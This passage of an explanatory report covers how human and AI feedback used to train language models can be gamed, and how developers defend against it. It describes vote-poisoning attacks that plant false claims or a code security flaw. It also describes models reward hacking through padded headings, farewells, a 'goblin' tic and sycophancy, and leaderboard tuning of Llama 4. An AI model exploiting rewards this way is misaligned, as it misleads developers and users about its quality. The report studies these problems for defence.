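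They then had the model choose between a true and a false statement. For a made-up animal, it picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. On the animal and the financial news, it reverted to what it had learned before. Even with 5,000 false votes in a dataset of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of answers. The exception was computer code, where the model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its programs after training with 200 false votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily shift a model towards something it already does than overwrite what it has learned.

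If they are right, vague criteria may be especially easy to game. A model can already write in a chatty tone or with a political slant, and nobody can look up whether a tone is correct. Votes might therefore change a model's tone or slant more easily than the facts it states, though the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers also simulated the voting records rather than testing a real product. They assumed that one person can supply hundreds of votes on a single subject and that the developer trains on them without removing suspicious ones. At Meta, where about one message in a thousand receives a heart, 200 hearts from one account for the same claim would stand out, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts. Hillel and colleagues report lower figures for a training method that learns from pairs of answers, 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers, though they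 call the effects comparable.

There is less evidence from deployed systems, but Han and colleagues describe some of the feedback from Meta's users as adversarial. Users can also game a finished model without giving feedback, by wording requests to resemble those it has learned to accept.

### Raters in a hurry

Paid raters have more reason to save time than to plant a claim. A rater who earns a fixed fee per comparison doubles their hourly pay by spending half as long on each. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors, nearly all of whom wrote prompts or evaluated answers for language models, and describes companies that cut wages to the bare minimum.

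Unclear instructions add to the problem. According to Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, one woman who rates answers for Google told the Guardian that raters usually get as little information as possible, or guidelines that change too fast to apply consistently. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces Google's reply that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's measurements more than its rewards. These interview accounts don't show how many ratings were careless.

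The kind of carelessness among raters matters more than the amount, because random errors mostly cancel out while a shared rule of thumb becomes part of the reward. If a fifth of raters click at random and 63% of the rest prefer answer A, A's share of the votes falls to 60% and the reward gap falls from 0.53 to 0.42, which still favours A. If a fifth of raters instead always pick the longer answer and the others don't care about length, longer answers win 60% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of length, twice the reward that made farewells spread in the earlier example.

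#### Ratings written with AI

A rater can also hand the work to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In July of the same year, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a rate of about a third among 168 workers on Prolific, another site for paid online tasks (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated this with a classifier, which flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text but only 9% of the others.

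The summaries the classifier flagged kept more of the essential keywords (40.1% versus 31.2%) but were more similar to one another. A developer who checked only quality might have preferred them.

Both studies are dated, and both measured chatbot use in writing tasks. The share of raters who use a chatbot to choose between answers could be lower, because a chatbot saves less time on a single click than on a summary. But chatbots have become far more common since the studies, which could raise that share.

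*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with a language model's suggestions in view. Those who saw the suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade a language model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers supplied the suggestions in this experiment, but a rater who secretly consults a chatbot would probably be influenced in the same way, and the developer would then record the chatbot's judgements as human preferences.

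### Tuning models for public votes

Developers benefit from approval because a high rank on a public comparison site brings attention and customers. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, whose operators later called themselves LMArena and then Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one by whatever standard they choose. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores.

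In April 2025, Meta promoted its new model Llama 4 Maverick by citing its second place on LMArena. An "experimental chat version" that differed from the released model had earned this rank. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

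heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules hadn't expressly forbidden customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his account that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The choice of version was therefore deliberate, whether or not it broke a rule.

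These were real votes on a live site, which makes the episode stronger evidence than a simulation. But a fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference, because many models on the list had nearly the same score. The two versions may also have differed in more than style.

#### Publishing only the best of many versions

A developer can win votes without extra training by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best, which is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

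Part of the winning version's lead is luck in the votes it received, and this part disappears as new votes come in. The rest remains because voters prefer that version.

Researchers and operators disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they give about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. On the site's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so gains of 100 and 50 points correspond to winning 64% and 57% of contests against an otherwise equal model. The gain depends mainly on how much the versions' scores differ. If the scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

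Arena replied that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of contests, and said that this gain shrinks to zero with fresh votes. It also denied favouritism, saying that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for.

Singh and colleagues had also entered models of their own. Two copies of the same model scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference that chance easily explains. Two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Nine other models ranked between these two versions, although the two versions' margins of error overlap a little. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

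Arena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This follows if voters' preferences are the standard, but not if votes are a proxy for something else, such as how useful the model is at work.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data taken from contests on the site. They then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from visitors. The version trained without the site's data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the version trained with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, these two versions scored 66.5% and 65.9% respectively.

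The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to one test without improving in general. But MMLU doesn't test conversation, so the model may have got better at answering the questions that visitors ask. Arena adds that an AI judge, not voters, picked the winners. The experiment still shows that a developer with access to the site's data could do better on prompts of the same kind.

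### How well the defences work

| Defence | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diluting false votes with ordinary ones | Experiment with simulated votes | With 100 ordinary votes for each false one, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time |
| Filtering out hearts that teach a model not to refuse | Real reactions at Meta | Marginal improvement |
| Asking workers not to use AI and showing them the text as an image | Experiment with paid workers | Estimated use of AI fell from 27.6% to 15.9% |
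| Adjusting votes for length and formatting | Public comparison site | The experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell from second to fifth place |

Diluting false votes with ordinary ones does little. In an experiment, Hillel and colleagues found that the manipulation's success depended mainly on the number of false votes, not their share. They suggest this is because false votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other things and don't counteract them. Limiting how many votes one account can contribute on a subject might work better, but the researchers didn't test this.

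Meta kept adversarial reactions in its training data, partly because heavy filtering might have introduced new biases. Han and colleagues propose rewarding predicted heart reactions only when an answer also scores high for helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn credit at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. The idea is reasonable, but they left it for later work.

Asking workers directly not to use a language model led them to keep fewer of the essential keywords, even in summaries that the classifier labelled as human-written. Of 31 workers who left clear traces of AI use, such as an impossibly short completion time, only 11 admitted it. Blocking copy and paste can make workers who still use AI harder to detect, because it removes the evidence of pasting.

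Developers could also give less weight to raters who often disagree with their colleagues. This would catch raters who click at random, but under a vague criterion it can reward a shared shortcut. In the earlier case, a fifth of raters always pick the longer answer and the others split evenly. An honest rater then agrees with a randomly chosen colleague half the time, while a rater who goes by length agrees 60% of the time and would gain influence. So would raters who all consult the same chatbot. Checking raters against the developer's own verdicts avoids this, but it requires the large number of comparisons calculated above.

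Adjusting for style corrects only for the features that someone chose to measure. The adjustment lowered the experimental Maverick by three places, but it still ranked far above the released version. Voters may have liked its tone, which an adjustment for length and formatting would not remove, or its answers may have been better. The adjustment can also overcorrect, because some long answers win votes for their content.

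The site's operators have also changed their rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that in September 2025 the site began to filter out misplaced requests, such as a request for a picture in the text rankings. Users vote honestly on such requests, but their votes are a poor measure of how well a model writes.

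Arena's April 2026 rules require a developer that offers a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena removes the model from the rankings if they differ. Scores from votes on an unreleased model remain preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove most of the effect of luck. Developers may test several versions of a model in private, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests to help them improve it. A company can therefore still tune a model to voters' tastes, as long as it releases that same model.

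## Whether a more exact criterion solves the problem

Removing dishonest votes leaves the criterion as loose as before. A developer could instead replace a word such as "helpful" with more exact rules. Judges who agree on what a rule requires have less reason to fall back on length or tone. If the model still learns a bad habit, the developer can look for the rule that rewarded it and correct that rule. But this helps only if the rules still describe what the developer wanted.

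### Rewriting rules until judges agree

He and colleagues tested whether new wording can reduce disagreement. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judge whether responses complied with rules adapted from Claude's constitution. It judged each response 12 times, each time with a different instruction about how to read the rule. One instruction asked for a narrow reading based on the wording, another for a broad reading based on the purpose, and the other ten followed more specific conventions of legal interpretation. The researchers chose the five rules on which these readings disagreed most, and had a smaller model rewrite them:

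1. The rewriting model sees a rule and three conversations on which the readings had disagreed.
2. It proposes ten new wordings.
3. The judge applies each wording to a set of difficult conversations, using all 12 readings.
4. The wording with the lowest average entropy goes into the next round. The process stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the improvement falls below 0.01.

In a second version, they trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning. Its reward was

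(1 − c) × (1 − average entropy) + c × (1 − edit distance)

where c sets the importance of staying close to the original text. The edit distance measures how many characters have changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is a poor guide to meaning, since "must" and "must not" are only four characters apart. The researchers therefore also asked seven people whether the meaning had changed, and selected rewrites in which most of them saw no substantial shift.

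They then tested the selected rewrites on 5,000 other real conversations with chatbots. The table shortens the rules.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
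| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by between 72% and 95%. The entropy is 0.41 when one of the 12 readings of a conversation differs from the rest. For the rule about threats to humanity, disagreement therefore fell from the equivalent of one differing reading in every conversation to one in about 8% of conversations.

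The rule about torture shows why such a fall in disagreement can mislead. The original wording, "discourage and oppose", invites a pointless dispute over a reply about a spreadsheet, which neither opposes torture nor promotes it. (This is the original according to the paper's list of rules, but its discussion describes the change in the opposite direction.) The new wording avoids that dispute, but it also permits a neutral answer to a question about torture, which the original would have ruled out. If the developer wanted the model to speak against torture, the judges now agree on the wrong standard. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements don't guarantee that a rule matches its maker's intent.

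A rule that every answer passes would have zero entropy but would be useless as a reward, because training relies on differences between answers. Low entropy therefore helps only if the rule still separates good answers from bad ones. The test also used a single judge model under 12 instructions, so different models or people might still disagree about the new wordings.

The researchers also tried keeping the wording of the rules and telling the judges how to interpret it. They gave five models the same 12 instructions, using the five rules on which those models disagreed most. For every rule, disagreement was at or near its highest without an instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on "minimize assumptions about the user", but only a few reduced it on "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

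This approach takes little effort and can preserve a broad rule that covers unforeseen cases. However, narrow and broad readings of the rule can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer, so choosing an instruction partly decides what the rule means. The developer has to base that choice on something other than agreement.

### What exact rules leave out

Narrower rules conflict less often but cover fewer cases. Buyl and colleagues argue that making principles more specific may only replace conflict with indifference, while adding principles does the reverse. They didn't measure this trade-off, but a simple calculation illustrates it. Suppose a developer has 20 independent principles, each equally likely to favour either of two answers.

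| Chance that a principle takes a side | Consensus | Conflict | All principles silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 3% | 67% |
| 4% | 45% | 11% | 44% |
| 7% | 51% | 25% | 23% |
| 10% | 47% | 40% | 12% |

Under these assumptions, the principles agree on a choice in at most about half of all cases. Real principles agree more often if related ones tend to favour the same answer. But in the two datasets that Buyl and colleagues examined, cases where no principle favoured either answer were already at least twice as common as cases where principles conflicted. Narrower principles would have reduced the conflicts but left more cases where no principle favoured an answer.

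Developers can respond by ranking the principles, which settles conflicts without making any principle narrower. They can also write a separate rubric for each prompt, so that no item has to apply to every conversation. Unlike a general principle, a rubric for a question about colds can mention fluids and fever.

It is easier for a rubric's author to list what a good answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied had the same weakness on a larger scale.

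The obvious remedy is to add criteria that subtract marks for faults. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, RIFL, in *Rubric Dropout*. It attaches a fixed set of these criteria to the rubric. They don't test it, but they point out that someone has to write the criteria. The method also covers only failures that the developer already knows about. A penalty for padding could have helped with long answers, but nobody at OpenAI had a reason to write a penalty for goblins before November 2025.

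Exact rules may also encourage literal compliance. A model rewarded for including three examples can supply three useless ones. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, answers produced late in ordinary training were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but added little content. On science questions, every late answer reached the maximum length.

This evidence also counts against vague criteria. Many of the criteria were general phrases such as "well-organized", which a policy might satisfy on any prompt by opening with a bulleted summary. The researchers prefer specific, checkable criteria but consider them hard to write for a large dataset. Literal compliance seems to depend less on how exact a criterion is than on whether the same simple trick satisfies it every time.

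### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tries to make such tricks less reliable. At each training step, the method removes a random share of the rubric's criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from those that remain:

reward = Σ mₖ wₖ sₖ / Σ mₖ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is 1 if the judge finds it satisfied, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion is kept for that step. The method scores all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison remains fair. It draws a new selection of criteria the next time the prompt comes up.

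Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points because it satisfies a single criterion with a weight of 6. Another also leads by 6 points, but earns them from six criteria with a weight of 1 each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers keep an average lead of 3 points. The first answer's lead is always either 6 or 0, while the second's is between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. In general, the variance of the lead is

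f(1 − f) Σ wₖ² δₖ²

where f is the share of criteria removed and δₖ is the answer's advantage over the group's average on criterion k. Squaring the weights makes the signal noisiest for an answer that depends on one heavy criterion. This noise should slow the learning of single-criterion tricks more than the learning of broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it as the cause.

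The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on medical and science prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the models' answers on two separate tests, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives these scores for the largest model, and the late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
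|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The advantage persisted with longer training, so the method did more than delay the same collapse by a few hundred steps. In medicine, much of the gain came from criteria about whether an answer considered the patient's situation. By the end of training, answers met 31.3% of these without dropout and 44.0% with half the criteria dropped.

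Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points higher than the late average with dropout. The method is therefore most useful to someone who can't locate the peak. That could be common, since the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

The results also vary, and each comes from a single training run. For the smallest model, dropping half the criteria did not improve the medical results, and for the largest, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers lowered the medical score late in training to 27.0, perhaps because it concentrated optimisation on criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

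Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If each of two near-copies has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them together, which improved the scores further for all three model sizes. Neither version can supply a criterion that the rubric lacks, so an answer that places Paris in Asia will go unpenalised if no item covers that error.

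### Attacking a rubric before training

The method in *Rubric Armor*, called RubricArmor, looks for missing criteria before training starts. It uses several language models in a loop:

1. An attacker writes an answer meant to satisfy every item of the rubric despite a serious fault.
2. A verifier checks that the answer does receive full marks.
3. A separate quality judge confirms that the fault is real and makes the answer much worse.
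4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The system accepts the revision if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. For the question about France, it adds a check on the geography.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The number of criteria per rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

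The faulty answers were important to this result. When the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat questions, rubrics repaired this way did worse than unrepaired ones, perhaps because they penalised faults that weren't real. When the attacker wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate fault, accuracy was 72.8%.

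The researchers also trained three small models with the rubrics as rewards. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, but often by a small margin. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions, rose from 28.9% before training to 31.9% with rubrics from the best competing method in the first experiment and to 33.6% with RubricArmor. Without the length adjustment, the competing method was slightly ahead. The researchers infer that RubricArmor's gains came less from longer and more heavily formatted answers, but they call this only indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking. They didn't track whether the reward and a stronger judge's score diverged during training.

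The loop also depends on a model that can identify bad answers. That is realistic for geography questions, but a quality judge may be no better than anyone else at deciding whether a borderline joke is playful. The quality judge also examines only one answer at a time. If an attacker wrote a charming answer that mentioned one goblin, the judge would be right to find no serious fault. A judge would have to examine many answers to different prompts together to detect a habit of mentioning goblins.

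### Revising the rubric as the model learns

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric identifies weak criteria only after the policy's behaviour has exposed them. It first changes how the judge gives credit. For each criterion, the judge scores the answer from 0 to 1 on whether it satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether it supports that content with evidence, and the lowest score becomes the credit. A vague remark about regional guidelines should therefore receive no credit on a criterion that requires a question about the patient's location.

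After each stage of training, Fan and Yoon adjust the weights. Criteria that the policy fails more often than average become more important, and the others less so. The change in the logarithm of a weight is

η × (error rate for that group of criteria − average error rate)

where η is the step size. With η at 0.5, an error rate of 60% and an average of 40%, the weight grows by about 11%. Limits on the changes ensure that an optional criterion never outweighs an essential one of the same type.

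In one system, a language model proposes clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion, using an answer from the policy as a guide. The system accepts the change only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review finds the requirement unchanged. This test is stricter than the entropy test of He and colleagues, because the new wording has to reproduce particular verdicts as well as reduce disagreement. Any mistake in the original rubric or the panel's verdicts can still carry over into the new wording.

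The main test covered text questions on medicine and questions about dental images. The results below are for PubMedQA, where models answer yes, no or maybe to questions about medical research.

| Starting model | Ordinary GRPO | Best other training algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

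Fan and Yoon emphasise MetaRubric's gain of 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. Its advantage over the best of three other training algorithms, none of which revises the rubric, is only 0.2 to 1.8 points. With Qwen3-4B on HealthBench-Hard, one of these algorithms did slightly better than MetaRubric. Each result comes from one training run, so such small differences could be due to chance.

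Switching off parts of the method gives better evidence that revision matters. When Fan and Yoon froze the wording and the weights, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard dropped by 3.2 points. Removing the checks for content and evidence lowered it by 1.2 points.

They also tested whether the finished rubric was enough on its own. By the end of training, the system had revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria, and the average criterion had grown from 41 to 46 words. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model with this final rubric held fixed. Its HealthBench-Hard score rose from 8.83 to only 9.04, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 10.56 for ordinary GRPO.

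Almost all of the gain disappeared when the model was trained on the final rubric, so clearer wording was probably not the main cause. Fan and Yoon suggest that the gain came from matching the rubric to the policy's changing mistakes, so criteria emphasised late in training may be unsuitable at the start. This is one run on a small model, but it suggests that developers can't always perfect a rubric once and then reuse it.

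### Counting approval only for helpful answers

A developer who wants to keep a loose signal such as hearts but limit the damage it can do could count hearts only when an answer is also helpful. Han and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it. In Meta's set-up, only the predicted hearts determined which answer training reinforced on the prompts chosen for hearts, so the proposal would add helpfulness as a condition.

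Suppose the model writes four answers to a user who has just said hello.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Predicted chance of a heart |
|---|---|---|
| A warm goodbye | 0.4 | 0.30% |
| A warm greeting with a useful question | 1.5 | 0.20% |
| A plain greeting with a useful question | 1.6 | 0.08% |
| A rambling greeting | 0.9 | 0.10% |

Training on hearts alone reinforces the goodbye. Adding a requirement that answers score at least 1.3 for helpfulness makes training reinforce the warm greeting with a question instead. A general penalty on the word "bye" could have the same effect here, but it would also discourage goodbyes to users who are leaving.

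A weighted sum of the two scores is less strict than a constraint, because enough extra hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness. Under a constraint, hearts only affect the choice between answers that are already helpful enough.

Helpfulness scores are only relative, so a fixed threshold of 1.3 might be easy to reach on one prompt and impossible on another. A better rule might require an answer to score no more than, say, 0.1 below a typical answer from the starting model. The margin would have to be small, because farewells spread at Meta even when average helpfulness barely fell. Training can also exploit the helpfulness reward model that the constraint relies on.

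### Relying on broad principles and human judgement

Some developers prefer broad principles to lists of rules. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on AI feedback guided by a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle didn't mention power. More detailed constitutions still gave better control over specific kinds of harm, and the researchers concluded that both approaches have value.

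Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude favours judgement over strict rules, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious dangers. It argues that training a model on a narrow rule may affect its behaviour more widely. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the user, might come to put protecting itself ahead of meeting the user's needs. This is Anthropic's reasoning, not an experimental result.

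Broad principles leave more to the judge. In experiments by He and colleagues, the rules about threats and risks to humanity were among those that produced the most disagreement between different readings. The 2023 result suggests that a model can still apply such a principle well enough to avoid blatant faults. It is much weaker evidence about a quality such as playfulness, where faults are a matter of degree and may appear only over many conversations.

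Developers can also use judgement outside the reward, when they decide whether to release a model. Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced staff who know its published specification well talk to the new model, in sessions it informally calls "vibe checks". These staff also rely on taste. Before the GPT-4o incident, only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and these focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track overall progress.

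After the incident, OpenAI promised that concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability and personality could also block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or qualitative. It also planned an optional early test phase in which users could give direct feedback before some launches.

A tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" is as vague as any criterion a rater applies, but it is safer as a veto than as a reward, because training can't teach a model to satisfy a hunch that isn't part of the reward. If the company keeps revising a model until the testers stop objecting, there is still some pressure to satisfy them, but far less than thousands of training steps would apply. Vague unease will sometimes delay a good model, and a company under competitive pressure may be tempted to dismiss that unease, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

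OpenAI made this commitment within days of withdrawing the update, so it is evidence of what the company intended, not of what it has done since. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 despite its goblin habit, but that is a weak test of whether the company kept the commitment, because a mostly harmless tic may not have justified holding back the launch.
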